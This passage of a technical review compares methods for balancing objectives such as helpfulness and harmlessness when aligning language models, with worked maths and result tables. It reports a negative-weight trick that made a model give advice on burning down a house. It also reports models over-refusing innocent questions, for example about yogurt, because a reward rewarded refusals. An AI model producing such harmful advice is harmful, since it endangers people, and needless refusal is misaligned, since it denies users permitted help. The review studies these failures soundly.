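The percentage means little, because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every score would shrink the improvement to 3.6%. The humour specialist also has a higher average than either combination, and choosing among the three specialists at random would give 0.41, which is more than rewarded soups and almost as much as MOD. A developer might still want one of the combinations, since both score above zero on all three objectives and no specialist does. Rewarded soups had a higher weighted score than MOD at three of the ten mixed weightings that Shi and colleagues tried, all three of which put at least 40% of the weight on helpfulness.

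They also tested imperfect specialists, which they made by stopping the training of three Mistral-7B models early. With each of four penalties, MOD at equal weights had a higher average score across five qualities than rewarded soups, but it beat the best single specialist with only two of the penalties. Xie and colleagues later criticised MOD for depending too heavily on the specialists' abilities and for the memory needed to keep them all loaded.

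Mixing probabilities can combine models of different sizes, which averaging parameters cannot. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models. With three quarters of the weight on the coding model, the combination solved 45% of programming problems, up from 42% for the coding model alone, and 44% of school mathematics problems, up from 33%. With equal weights, the combination solved 22% of programming problems, fewer than any of the three models alone.

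The weights can even be negative, as long as they sum to one. Shi and colleagues gave a helpful specialist a weight of 5 and a harmless one a weight of −4, and MOD gave enthusiastic advice when asked about burning down a house. Averaging the specialists' parameters with the same weights produced a model that only repeated the word "Start". A specialist trained to be harmless can therefore be used to make another model more harmful.

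### How far averaging parameters falls short

Weight merging adds another approximation, since a merged model's outputs only roughly equal the weighted average of the specialists' outputs. If those outputs are logits, the scores that a model converts into token probabilities, averaging them is the same as MOD's rule. Merging matches that rule exactly if the specialists differ only in a final linear layer. Otherwise it approximates token-level mixing, which itself only approximates the mixture of whole answers.

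Shi and colleagues prove that interpolating the specialists' parameters may not produce the best compromise at any coefficient. Their example is a small network with three possible answers and three rewards that each give 1 to a different answer and 0 to the others. The starting model gives the answers equal probability, and β is 1. Each specialist raises its answer's logit to 1 through two weights in successive layers, both equal to 1. In a blend where a specialist has coefficient λ, both of its weights become λ, so its answer's logit is λ². An equal blend of two specialists therefore gives each of their answers a logit of 0.25 instead of the ideal 0.5.

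For preference weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the second logit must exceed the first by 1/3 and the third must exceed it by 2/3. This requires coefficients of at least 0.58 and 0.82, which sum to more than one, so no weighted average of the specialists works. Task arithmetic would solve this case because its coefficients need not sum to one. The theorem shows only that averaging is not guaranteed to work in every case, and it doesn't measure how much averaging loses in a typical language model.

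Another of their tests shows that merging can fail even when the specialists behave as they should. They used two T5-Large models, one trained for relevance and one for factuality. In one model, they flipped the signs of two matrices in each of the last two attention layers. The flips cancelled out, so the model's outputs stayed the same and MOD was unaffected, but merging became noticeably worse. Training from a shared start is unlikely to cause such flips.

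Rame and colleagues identify conditions under which merging works. They assume the specialists are close enough that each reward falls quadratically as the parameters move away from that reward's specialist. If the two rewards fall equally steeply along each parameter, the best compromise for any preference weights lies on the straight line between the specialists, and merging can reach it exactly. If their relative steepness differs from one parameter to another, each parameter has its own ideal merging coefficient, so no single coefficient is best for all of them.

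For two objectives with equal weights, let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' steepness along any parameter. Let Δ be the reward that each specialist's objective loses at the other's parameters, assumed here to be the same for both. Their bound on the weighted reward lost by merging then simplifies to

loss ≤ ¼ · [(M − 1)/(M + 1)]² · Δ

The loss is at most 3% of Δ when M is 2 and 17% when M is 10, and it never exceeds 25%.

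An example with two parameters reaches this bound. Suppose the helpfulness reward is ten times as steep along the first parameter as along the second, and the reverse is true of the harmlessness reward. Each specialist scores 1 on its own objective and 0 on the other. The ideal model keeps the first parameter close to the helpful specialist's value and the second close to the harmless specialist's, and scores 0.92 on both objectives. An equal blend sets both parameters halfway between the specialists' values and scores 0.75. This is better than the average of 0.5 from choosing a specialist by coin toss, which may help explain why rewarded soups often did well in experiments without reaching the best trade-off.

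This analysis gives another reason to expect trouble when rewards conflict strongly. Their specialists are farther apart, and the rewards probably also differ more in which parameters affect them most, which increases M. Rame and colleagues suggest giving each parameter its own coefficient, based on an estimate of its steepness, but note that this is hard to compute for a network with billions of parameters.

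A developer can also train the adapters together, so that they learn to work as a blend. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) did this with four models and reached a higher hypervolume on helpfulness and harmlessness than every policy-merging method in its comparison.

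## How does one training run balance objectives that conflict?

The simplest way to train on several objectives together is to pool their data, for example by running DPO on comparisons about helpfulness and comparisons about harmlessness. The proportions of the mixture then act as preference weights, even if nobody chose them. Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-Decoupled*, warn that if most annotators care about helpfulness and a minority about harmlessness, the model will inherit the majority's priorities. A developer using reward models can do the equivalent by combining their scores with fixed weights. Either method takes only one ordinary training run.

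### How an easy reward takes over

When the rewards have fixed weights, a reward that varies more among the answers to a prompt has more influence on training. Rescaling the rewards fixes this, but an objective can also dominate because it is easier.

Suppose a model is trained on a hard maths problem with three rewards, for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Each reward is 0 or 1 and has a weight of 1/3. The model writes ten answers. Five are short and clear but wrong, so each scores 2/3. Four fail on all three and score 0. The only correct answer is long and unclear, so it scores 1/3. GRPO makes that answer less likely because its score is below the group's average of about 0.37.

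*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) proves that, in a small KL-penalised step, an objective improves if its reward has a positive covariance with the combined score across the model's own answers, and gets worse if the covariance is negative. Here the covariance is 0.15 for conciseness and −0.003 for accuracy. Once nearly all answers are short and clear, those two rewards no longer distinguish between answers and accuracy drives the update again, but by then the model may have stopped writing the correct answer.

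### A step that improves every objective

The gradient gᵢ is the direction in parameter space that raises objective i fastest. A small step along a direction d changes that objective in proportion to gᵢ·d. Two gradients conflict when g₁·g₂ is negative, because a step along either one then lowers the other objective.

Suppose the gradients of two objectives are g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−3, 1). Their average is (−1, 0.5), and a small step in that direction changes objective 1 by −1 and objective 2 by +3.5, each multiplied by the step size. Equal weights therefore make objective 1 worse, even though some directions improve both objectives.

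The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri introduced in 2009, finds such a direction. It considers every weighted average of the gradients (their convex hull) and takes the shortest:

minimise over α:  ‖α₁g₁ + … + α_m g_m‖,  with αᵢ ≥ 0 and α₁ + … + α_m = 1

In the example, weights of α on g₁ and 1 − α on g₂ give the vector (4α − 3, 1 − α). Its squared length, (4α − 3)² + (1 − α)², is smallest at α = 13/17, which gives d = (1/17, 4/17). Then g₁·d = 1/17 and g₂·d = −3/17 + 4/17 = 1/17, so both objectives improve equally. The improvements are equal because the shortest vector from the origin to the line between g₁ and g₂ meets that line at a right angle. If the shortest vector is one of the gradients itself, the other objective improves at least as much.

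If the shortest vector is zero, no direction improves every objective to a first approximation, and the model is *Pareto stationary*. With smooth objectives, every model on the Pareto front meets this condition, but many other models do too, including some that are only locally good. The condition also doesn't determine which compromise the developer gets. If each objective falls off equally in all directions around its specialist's parameters, every point on the line between the two specialists is stationary, including the specialists themselves. The gradient for helpfulness is zero at the helpful specialist, so MGDA would stop there immediately, however harmful the model was.

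Papers in this area often guarantee convergence to a Pareto stationary point. Training with fixed weights has much the same property, because the weighted sum of the gradients is zero when training converges. MGDA also keeps any objective from getting worse during training, at least for small steps and exact gradients.

### Correcting for unequal gradients

MGDA is also sensitive to the scale of the rewards. If the developer multiplies the second reward by ten, a weighted sum favours objective 2 even more, but MGDA favours it less. MGDA equalises the gains in the new units, so in the original units objective 2 improves only a tenth as much as objective 1. An objective that has nearly finished improving also slows the others, because the shortest vector cannot be longer than the smallest gradient.

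In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO), Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore divide each gradient by its length raised to a power p before finding the shortest combination. With p = 1, every gradient has length 1, so the scale of the rewards no longer matters. For two objectives, the shortest combination is then the average of the two unit gradients, so the method amounts to equal weighting after a different kind of rescaling.

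They tested GAPO on Mistral-7B, using reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 2.06 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 3.42 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 6.64 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 7.70 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 7.24 |

Safe RLHF maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. The starting model was already close to that limit, which probably explains why harmlessness barely improved. The reward models that produced these scores also guided the training, but GAPO with p = 1 also beat Safe RLHF when GPT-4o compared their responses to separate prompts.

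The table does not include a fixed weighting. For that comparison, Li and colleagues used a variant of GAPO that adds the unit gradients in proportion to the user's preference weights. The variant usually beat a fixed weighted reward when the weight on helpfulness was 0.4 or 0.6, and did slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. Both methods clearly beat rewarded soups. Storing a full gradient for each objective would take too much memory, so GAPO uses only the last layer's gradients to choose the direction. How reliably it improves every objective therefore depends on how closely that layer resembles the rest of the network.

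MGDA-Decoupled, the method of Vári-Kakas and colleagues, is designed to favour the objectives with the most left to gain. It estimates how far an objective is from its optimum by dividing its loss by the length of its gradient. The method divides each gradient by its loss, uses MGDA to find coefficients for these scaled gradients, and applies the coefficients to the original gradients. On a two-parameter test problem where both losses had the same optimum, it reached that optimum in 265 steps, compared with 319 for unit-length gradients and 1,201 for equal weights. Plain MGDA stalled. The method can harm an objective when the losses differ, because the coefficients are calculated for the scaled gradients but applied to the original ones.

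*Dynamic reward weighting* does almost the opposite. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each objective's weight at every step by an exponential function of gᵢ·(g₁ + … + g_m), the dot product of that objective's gradient with the sum of all the gradients, then rescales the weights to sum to one. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large or points the same way as the others. In the worked example, these products are −2 for objective 1 and 7 for objective 2, so the weight shifts towards objective 2, which already had the advantage.

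For the same two gradients, the rules give quite different steps:

| Rule | Weights on g₁ and g₂ | Change in objective 1 | Change in objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.50, 0.50 | −1.00 | +3.50 |
| MGDA | 0.76, 0.24 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| GAPO, p = 1 (weights rescaled to sum to one) | 0.76, 0.24 | +0.04 | +0.12 |
| MGDA-Decoupled, if loss 2 is 1.5 times loss 1 | 0.68, 0.32 | −0.27 | +1.13 |
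| Dynamic weighting, starting from equal weights | under 0.50, over 0.50 | below −1.00 | above +3.50 |

The rule behind dynamic weighting makes more sense when improving one objective helps the others. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Conciseness improved quickly, and its weight soon fell from a third to about a fifth, with most of the difference going to accuracy. They compared dynamic weighting with three fixed weightings, averaging results over each run's best checkpoints. With GRPO, dynamic weighting reached 83.6% accuracy with 650 tokens per answer, while the fixed weightings reached 83.0% to 83.6% with 831 to 861 tokens. With RLOO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, one fixed weighting was more accurate (83.0% against 82.0%) but produced longer answers. On Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shortening answers reduced accuracy,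 and dynamic weighting helped little.

The same paper reports mixed results for a version meant for developers who already know their preference weights. This version keeps those weights and multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is higher when the latest checkpoint has enlarged the hypervolume. The factor changes the size of the update but not the balance between objectives, and it would cancel out in versions of GRPO that divide by the spread of rewards within a group.

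MGDA-Decoupled's gains were small. Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-0.5B with DPO on four objectives: instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. GPT-4o compared the models' answers with the best answers in the dataset. On Gemma, MGDA-Decoupled raised the overall net win rate (wins minus losses) by 2.3 points over the starting model, and no other method's gain was statistically significant. But on the separate objectives it beat equal fixed weights by only 0.3 to 0.7 points on Gemma and 0.3 to 1.4 on Qwen. The significance tests compared each method with the starting model, so they don't show that MGDA-Decoupled beats equal weights. The four objectives also overlap, so they conflict little.

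### Working on answers instead of gradients

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (PAMA; He and Maghsudi, 2025) applies MGDA's rule to advantages instead of separate gradients. An advantage measures how much better a piece of an answer turned out than expected. PAMA first sets negative advantages to zero. The rule then selects the smallest of the resulting values, because the smallest weighted average of several non-negative numbers is the smallest number itself. Applied to one answer at a time, this means that an answer is reinforced only if it beats expectations on every objective, and its smallest advantage determines how strongly.

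Their main argument for this is that it saves computation. With ten objectives and ten billion parameters, comparing all the gradients takes about a trillion operations, while PAMA needs about ten. But by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a trillion operations is only enough to train such a model on 17 tokens. Computing and storing ten separate gradients is the larger burden. Vári-Kakas and colleagues found that comparing gradients added negligible overhead with four objectives on their small models.

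On GPT-2, trained to write long and positive film reviews, PAMA beat both a fixed weighting and an approximate form of MGDA on both rewards. On LLaMA-2 7B, where the objectives were harmlessness and length, PAMA scored 0.44 on harmlessness, against −0.13 for the fixed weighting and −0.28 for MGDA, but only 3.1 on length, against 5.4 and 9.1. PAMA made a different trade-off there, and He and Maghsudi are wrong to present it as plain superiority. When Lu and colleagues reimplemented PAMA for their maths experiments, it reached only 34% to 38% accuracy, possibly because its rule gives no credit for a correct answer that is too long.

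Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), the method in *Beyond Compromise*, goes the other way. Its premise is that a better compromise may lie beyond a valley where one objective has to get worse for a while, which MGDA would never cross. When a token has a negative advantage on one objective but the others gain overall, PLC shrinks the negative advantage. With two objectives, it multiplies it by

2 / (1 + exp(S/τ))

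where S is the other objective's advantage and τ sets how sharply the rule applies. Suppose a token has an advantage of 0.2 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness. An equal weighting gives −0.4, so training makes the token less likely. With τ = 0.05, PLC shrinks the −1 to −0.036 and the total becomes +0.08, so training makes it more likely. The formula never compares the size of the loss with the size of the gain, which seems risky when the losing objective is harmlessness.

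The experiments on Llama-3.1-8B don't show such a failure. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and PLC averaged 7.49, compared with 7.03 for GAPO and 6.18 for rewarded soups. However, a model trained on a single objective averaged 7.13, so GAPO was a weak baseline here. The only fixed weighting tested was PLC with the shrinking switched off, and its rewards levelled off at lower values. PLC is also sensitive to τ. In a test on humour and helpfulness, the two rewards summed to 2.72 at τ = 0.05, 1.66 at 0.5 and 2.38 at 1.

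Li and colleagues trained agents to use fewer tools, partly by ranking their answers. An answer gets the top rank if no other answer in its group dominates it, and the preference weights only adjust the order within a rank. In the maths example above, the correct but muddled answer would share the top rank with the five short, clear ones. If the adjustment within ranks is small, training would then make the model more likely to produce the muddled answer.

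### The case for fixed weights

Researchers in multi-task learning had a similar argument some years earlier. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared MGDA and several related methods with simply adding up the losses, on image classification and reinforcement learning. None consistently beat the plain sum when training with the sum included standard safeguards against overfitting and instability. Kurin and colleagues suspect that these methods often work by reducing overfitting, which techniques that need less computation also do. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) likewise found no gain over a weighted average of the losses in large experiments on language and vision.

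Most of these tasks don't compete over the same answer, so they are weaker evidence about helpfulness and harmlessness. But Lu and colleagues' results on Qwen3-8B point to the same conclusion. They trained the same fixed weightings under two sets of training settings, but trained the dynamic method, which adjusts weights from gradients, under only one. Under the other settings, which used a constant learning rate, the fixed weighting that favoured conciseness and clarity reached 83.7% accuracy with 650 tokens, nearly identical to the dynamic method's 83.6% with 650. With REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, equal fixed weights reached 79.8% with 872 tokens under the constant rate, while the dynamic method reached 80.2% with 1,202. Training settings mattered at least as much as the choice between fixed and changing weights.

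Lu and Jiang provide the broadest direct test on language models. They trained small Qwen models for accuracy, conciseness and clarity with nine methods, including fixed weights, MGDA, PAMA and Lu's own dynamic weighting. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, PAMA failed to learn, and under the other eight methods the answers became shorter and clearer while accuracy fell from its peak. On Qwen3-1.7B, PAMA failed again, but the other adaptive methods avoided the loss of accuracy that occurred with fixed weights. Accuracy also fell when the gradients did not strongly conflict, which suggests that gradient conflict is not the only cause. The starting model is another likely factor, because if it rarely writes the best answer, training can stall at solutions that satisfy only the easy objectives.

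Their own remedy, COVER, keeps the objectives' weights fixed until one objective's covariance with the training signal drops below a target, then raises that objective's weight. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, final accuracy was 43.5% with COVER and 35.8% with fixed weights. On GSM8K, where the objectives already improved together, COVER finished no more than 0.02 below fixed weights on any objective.

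Any comparison with well-tuned fixed weights should include the compute spent on tuning them. An adaptive method that only matched the best model from a whole grid of weights, but did so in one run, would save much of that compute. The saving depends on the method needing little tuning itself, and PLC's sensitivity to τ is a reason for doubt. Fixed weights also let a developer put more emphasis on harmlessness, which MGDA has no setting for.

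## Can one model learn every trade-off in a single run?

A conditioned model takes the preference weights as part of its input, so a user can give helpfulness a weight of 80% in one request and 30% in the next.

For each training prompt, the developer draws weights w from a distribution p. The model sees both the prompt and the weights, writes an answer and earns the weighted reward. Over the whole run, training aims to

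maximise over θ:  E_{w∼p}[ w₁J₁(θ, w) + … + w_mJ_m(θ, w) ]

where Jᵢ(θ, w) is the average reward on objective i when a model with parameters θ receives the weights w. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, train for this goal directly, and most other conditioned models pursue something close to it.

A model uses the same parameters for every w and trains for a limited time, so it tends to do best at the weights sampled most often from p. If it could learn the best answers for each w independently, the choice of p would hardly matter, as long as p covered every region of weights.

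### How the weights reach the model

In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) put target rewards in the prompt. They score every answer in an existing dataset with all the reward models, add the scores to the answer's prompt, and fine-tune the model to reproduce the answer. Bad answers are useful too, because they teach the model what a low score looks like. Such datasets contain few answers near the Pareto front, so the model then generates new answers to prompts with high target rewards. Yang and colleagues discard those below the 70th percentile on every objective and fine-tune again on the rest.

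The method converts users' weights into target rewards. With m objectives, an objective weighted at least 1/m has its target set to its highest reward in the training data, and a smaller weight lowers the target proportionally. For weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the first target is the maximum and the second is 60% of the way up its range. The developer therefore has to know each reward's range. Making every target proportional to its weight worked less well, probably because equal weights would then set middling targets for both objectives.

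In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) introduce MO-ODPO, which puts the objectives' weights in the prompt. The model writes two answers, and DPO treats the one with the higher weighted reward as preferred. If the answers have rewards of (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9), the first is preferred when the first objective has more than half the weight, and the second is preferred when that objective has less. The model can only get both cases right by using the weights. But if its two answers rarely differ like this, the weights seldom change which one is preferred, and the model has little to learn from them. Lee and colleagues suspect that this happened when they tried MO-ODPO on LLaMA-2-7B, where the Pareto front barely spread out even after four epochs.

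Panacea puts the weights into the model's parameters. It writes a low-rank adapter as a sum of simple patterns, as in the singular value decomposition, and reserves one pattern for each objective:

W = W₀ + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ_k u_k v_kᵀ + s·(w₁u_{k+1}v_{k+1}ᵀ + … + w_m u_{k+m}v_{k+m}ᵀ)

The model always applies the first k patterns, whatever trade-off the user asks for (Zhong and colleagues use k = 8). The strength of each other pattern is its objective's weight times s, a scale that the model learns separately for every matrix. The scale matters because the strengths of the shared patterns range from about 0.00001 to 0.01, and fixing s in advance made the front much worse. Zhong and colleagues also tried replacing the weighted sum with a goal that concentrates on the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score, which can find trade-offs in dents in the front. With DPO, this gave slightly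 lower hypervolumes than the weighted sum.

Conditional Language Policy, a 2024 method by Wang and colleagues, is closer to rewarded soups. It keeps separate parameters for each objective, in all or part of the network, and averages them according to the weight on each objective. Unlike rewarded soups, it trains the blends, at many sampled weights. Liu and colleagues describe a version that applies the weights in the attention layers. Gupta and colleagues object that a server would have to build a new blend for each user's weights, which takes a lot of computation when many users want different weights.

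Any of these methods can let users control harmlessness. Yang and colleagues warn that a malicious user could set harmful targets, and Karouzos and Aletras advise developers to test the available settings and restrict them where necessary.

### Which weights to train on

Several of these methods draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter αᵢ for each objective. If every αᵢ is 1, all sets of weights are equally likely. Larger values favour balanced weights, and values below 1 favour extreme ones.

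Suppose a model can behave like any of the three models from the first section: A at (0.9, 0.2), B at (0.2, 0.9) or C at (0.6, 0.6). If it ignores the weights and always behaves like C, its weighted reward is always 0.6. If it reads them, it can pick the best behaviour each time. How much it gains by doing so, and how often it practises the balanced behaviour, depend on the distribution:

| Sampling | Share of draws where C is best | Average gain from reading the weights |
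|---|---|---|
| Mostly extreme weights (α = 0.5) | 9% | 0.18 |
| Uniform (α = 1) | 14% | 0.13 |
| Mostly balanced weights (α = 5) | 34% | 0.04 |

If the objective weights used in training are mostly balanced, the model gains little from using them and may settle on one compromise. If they are mostly extreme, it gains much more from using them but gets little practice at balancing the objectives, so it may learn only A and B.

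Gupta and colleagues observed both failures. On helpfulness and harmlessness, a low α produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but not balance the two. On summaries, a high α made the model's results cluster around a single point. Lee and colleagues also found that the effect of α depended on the objectives. Of three fixed settings, α = 5 gave the best front for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness.

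Choosing the distribution of weights gets harder with more objectives. Under uniform sampling, the chance that any objective has more than half the weight is m/2^(m−1), where m is the number of objectives. That is 75% for three objectives but 2% for ten, so a model with ten objectives would almost never be trained to prioritise one of them.

An average can also be high when results are poor at a minority of weights. Suppose an update raises the weighted reward by 0.1 at 90% of the sampled weights and lowers it by 0.1 at the other 10%. The average rises by 0.08, so training favours the update.

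### Moving the distribution during training

MAESTRO, the method of Lee and colleagues, moves the distribution towards weights at which the model scores badly. Its goal is

maximise over θ, minimise over α:  E_{w∼Dir(α)}[ J_w(θ) ]

where J_w(θ) is the weighted reward at w. The two updates work against each other, so Lee and colleagues call the changing distribution an adversary. The weights enter through a prefix such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective. Every αᵢ starts at 1, and each round of training has four steps.

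1. The model answers eight prompts at weights drawn from the current distribution. Each reward becomes a number between 0 and 1, roughly the share of the other answers in the batch that it beats. The weighted sum of these numbers is the answer's score R.

2. For each objective, the method calculates

   gᵢ = average of (R − R̄) · (log wᵢ − E[log wᵢ])

   where R̄ is the batch's average score and E[log wᵢ] is the expected value under the current distribution. If answers score badly when objective i has an unusually large weight, gᵢ is negative.

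3. Each parameter changes to αᵢ · exp(−η gᵢ), with η = 0.1 for two objectives and 0.3 for three. Multiplying keeps the parameters positive, and the method also holds them between 0.001 and 100.

4. The model answers 64 prompts at weights drawn from the new distribution. It then learns from the weighted rewards through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far one update can move the model.

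With two objectives, E[log wᵢ] starts at −1. Suppose the batch has only two answers, one at weights (0.8, 0.2) that scores 0.2 below average and one at (0.2, 0.8) that scores 0.2 above. Then g is (−0.14, +0.14), and α changes from (1, 1) to about (1.014, 0.986). The average weight on the first objective rises from 50% to 50.7%. If balanced weights score worst instead, both parameters rise and the distribution concentrates around equal weights.

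Keeping a distribution has an advantage over always training at the single worst set of weights, because the worst set could change abruptly as the model improves. The upper limit on α keeps the distribution from shrinking to a point.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean the model has more to learn, though. With A, B and C, the best possible weighted reward is 0.9 at the extremes and 0.6 at equal weights, so even a perfect model would score lowest in the middle. Lee and colleagues do find that their method concentrates on weights between the extremes, which makes its success with humour and helpfulness somewhat puzzling, since a fixed distribution concentrated in the middle did badly on those objectives. Starting from uniform sampling may help, because the model can learn to respond to the weights before the distribution narrows. Measuring how far the model falls short of one trained separately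 at the same weights would target the problem more directly, but it would require the separate runs that MAESTRO is meant to avoid.

### How well it worked

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on LLaMA-2-7B. They used two sets of prompts for an assistant, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, and posts from Reddit TL;DR for summaries. The first two columns of hypervolumes come from BeaverTails and the third from Reddit, all averaged over five runs. The training costs are for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails:

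| Method | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Good and faithful summaries | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven separate runs | – | – | – | 101.94 |
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 | 8.95 |

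MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume on all three pairs, although its lead over Bone Soups on summaries was well within the variation between runs. Lee and colleagues call the two methods comparable on humour and helpfulness, which may fit their plots for HH-RLHF but doesn't fit the gap of 1.89 on BeaverTails. They ran Bone Soups without its final tuning step because the released code tuned on data that overlapped with the training set. They compared MAESTRO with the eleven separate runs using plotted fronts, and MAESTRO matched or exceeded the fronts from those runs.

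On harmlessness and helpfulness, it also did better at the weights where each method scored worst, with a weighted reward of 0.76 compared with 0.41 for Bone Soups. On summaries, Bone Soups had the higher minimum.

MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU-hours and each separate run took 9.3, so most of MAESTRO's saving comes from needing only one run. Rewards-in-Context and Panacea also produce a single model but used extra training stages or epochs, and such choices heavily affect how much compute they use relative to merging. In Yang and colleagues' own test, Rewards-in-Context took 153 GPU-hours, about a quarter of the 623 for rewarded soups, and five separate runs took 1,477. In Lee and colleagues' test, Rewards-in-Context took slightly more compute than rewarded soups.

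The quality rankings also conflict. Yang and colleagues found that Rewards-in-Context had a better front than rewarded soups or separate runs, also on LLaMA-2-7B. Zhong and colleagues reported a hypervolume of 915 for Panacea and 517 for rewarded soups on an older Llama model. In Lee and colleagues' test, both conditioned methods did worse than rewarded soups on the two assistant pairs. They had to write their own version of Panacea, and the original might have done better, even though they tried several learning rates.

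All these hypervolumes use scores from the reward models that guided training, so Lee and colleagues rescored the existing answers with different reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the front for Rewards-in-Context collapsed on both assistant datasets. That method trains a model to write answers that would get particular scores from particular reward models, which may explain why its results carried over so poorly to different ones.

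The second scoring also revealed a fault in the original harmlessness reward for HH-RLHF. With a high weight on harmlessness, models refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original reward model gave these refusals high scores, while the new one penalised them. The fault affected every method, so the results on BeaverTails, where many prompts are harmful, are a fairer test. Even there, MAESTRO with all its weight on harmlessness refused to name animals that people can hunt for fun.

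To learn different trade-offs, a conditioned model also needs rewards that really conflict. On BeaverTails, the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards ranked two answers the same way only 26% of the time. One pair of summary rewards agreed 44% of the time, which is close to chance, and MAESTRO gave nearly the same summaries at every setting. Even separate runs differed only slightly in their scores on that pair.

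### Is one model enough?

Lee and colleagues' main guarantee depends on a condition called realisability. Let V*(w) be the best weighted reward that a model of the same design could reach if it trained for w alone. The condition says that one set of parameters θ* comes within ε of this at every set of weights:

J_w(θ*) ≥ V*(w) − ε  for all w

Such a model is also within ε of the best possible worst case, since no model can exceed V*(w) at any w. But a developer would mostly want to know whether one model can serve every user almost as well as a dedicated one, and the condition assumes that it can. Zhong and colleagues make the same assumption, with ε = 0, in their proof that Panacea recovers the whole Pareto front. They call this assumption easy to satisfy, which seems optimistic for an adapter that gives each objective only one pattern per matrix.

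Theory gives some reason to expect ε to be small. Under the KL-penalised goal, the ideal model for any trade-off is given by a weighted product of the m ideal specialists' probabilities. A conditioned model therefore needs enough capacity for about m behaviours and a way to mix them, however many trade-offs users request. The mixing is still hard to learn because the product rule is exact only for whole answers.

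Separate runs offer a practical test, because ε must be at least the largest margin by which any of them beats the conditioned model. Lee and colleagues' plots show little or no such gap. In several studies the conditioned model wins, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to useful transfer between objectives. But a separate run that had reached its optimum could not lose at the weights it was trained for, unless the instructions in the conditioned model's prompt gave that model an advantage. These wins therefore suggest that the separate runs had not reached their optima, and that sharing helps when training is short. Golan, Finkelson and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *ParetoSlider* that, for image and video generation, one conditioned model matched or beat models trained for fixed trade-offs.

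LLaMA-2-7B dates from 2023, and results on newer models are less favourable to putting the objectives' weights in the prompt. Karouzos and Aletras tested this method, called prompt conditioning, on three Qwen models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. On helpfulness and harmlessness, it had a higher hypervolume than linearly merged specialists with all three Qwen models (0.78 against 0.74 on Qwen3.5-9B), but a much lower one with Olmo (0.44 against 0.62). With Olmo, raising an objective's weight by 0.1 lowered that objective's score in five of the ten steps.

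The second task combined maths problems with instructions about the answer's format or length. Here both prompt conditioning and Panacea had lower hypervolumes than merging all four models. On Qwen3.5-9B, changing the weights moved the prompt-conditioned model's accuracy by less than three percentage points, compared with 26 for the merged specialists.

Some details of the set-up may have made prompt conditioning perform worse. Karouzos and Aletras's prompts referred to the objectives by labels such as "pku_harmlessness" and "ifeval_constraint" without explaining them. Lee and colleagues found that MAESTRO, which Karouzos and Aletras did not test, covered less of the front when its descriptions of the objectives were removed. The conditioned model also trained on 32,000 answers, half as many as the two specialists together. Gupta and colleagues' model produced only a narrow range of trade-offs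 after one epoch but improved considerably with more training.

Karouzos and Aletras's method, the jointly trained adapters that beat merging on helpfulness and harmlessness, is also a conditioned model. It scales each adapter by its objective's weight, much as Conditional Language Policy does. It also beat merging on the maths task, with all four base models. On Qwen3.5-9B, changing the weights moved its helpfulness score by 1.93, compared with 0.30 for prompt conditioning. When they varied only the adapter mixture or only the reward weights during training, the range shrank to 0.12 and 0.14 respectively. The adapters apparently learn to produce different trade-offs only when the mixture and the reward weights change together. But with Olmo, a method that routes between separately trained adapters had the highest hypervolume on both tasks.

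Few experiments go beyond three objectives. Zhong and colleagues trained Panacea on up to ten, including humour, formality and sycophancy, and its hypervolume was 0.12 against 0.01 for rewarded soups. However, they trained those models to imitate answers written in each style and scored them by how well they predicted similar answers. They tested reinforcement learning on at most three objectives. If weights vary in steps of 0.1, ten objectives have 92,378 possible sets of weights, about three times the number of training prompts that Lee and colleagues took from BeaverTails. A conditioned model trained on as many prompts as Lee and colleagues used would have to interpolate for most sets of weights, much as merging does.

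## What changes when specialist models share information while they train?

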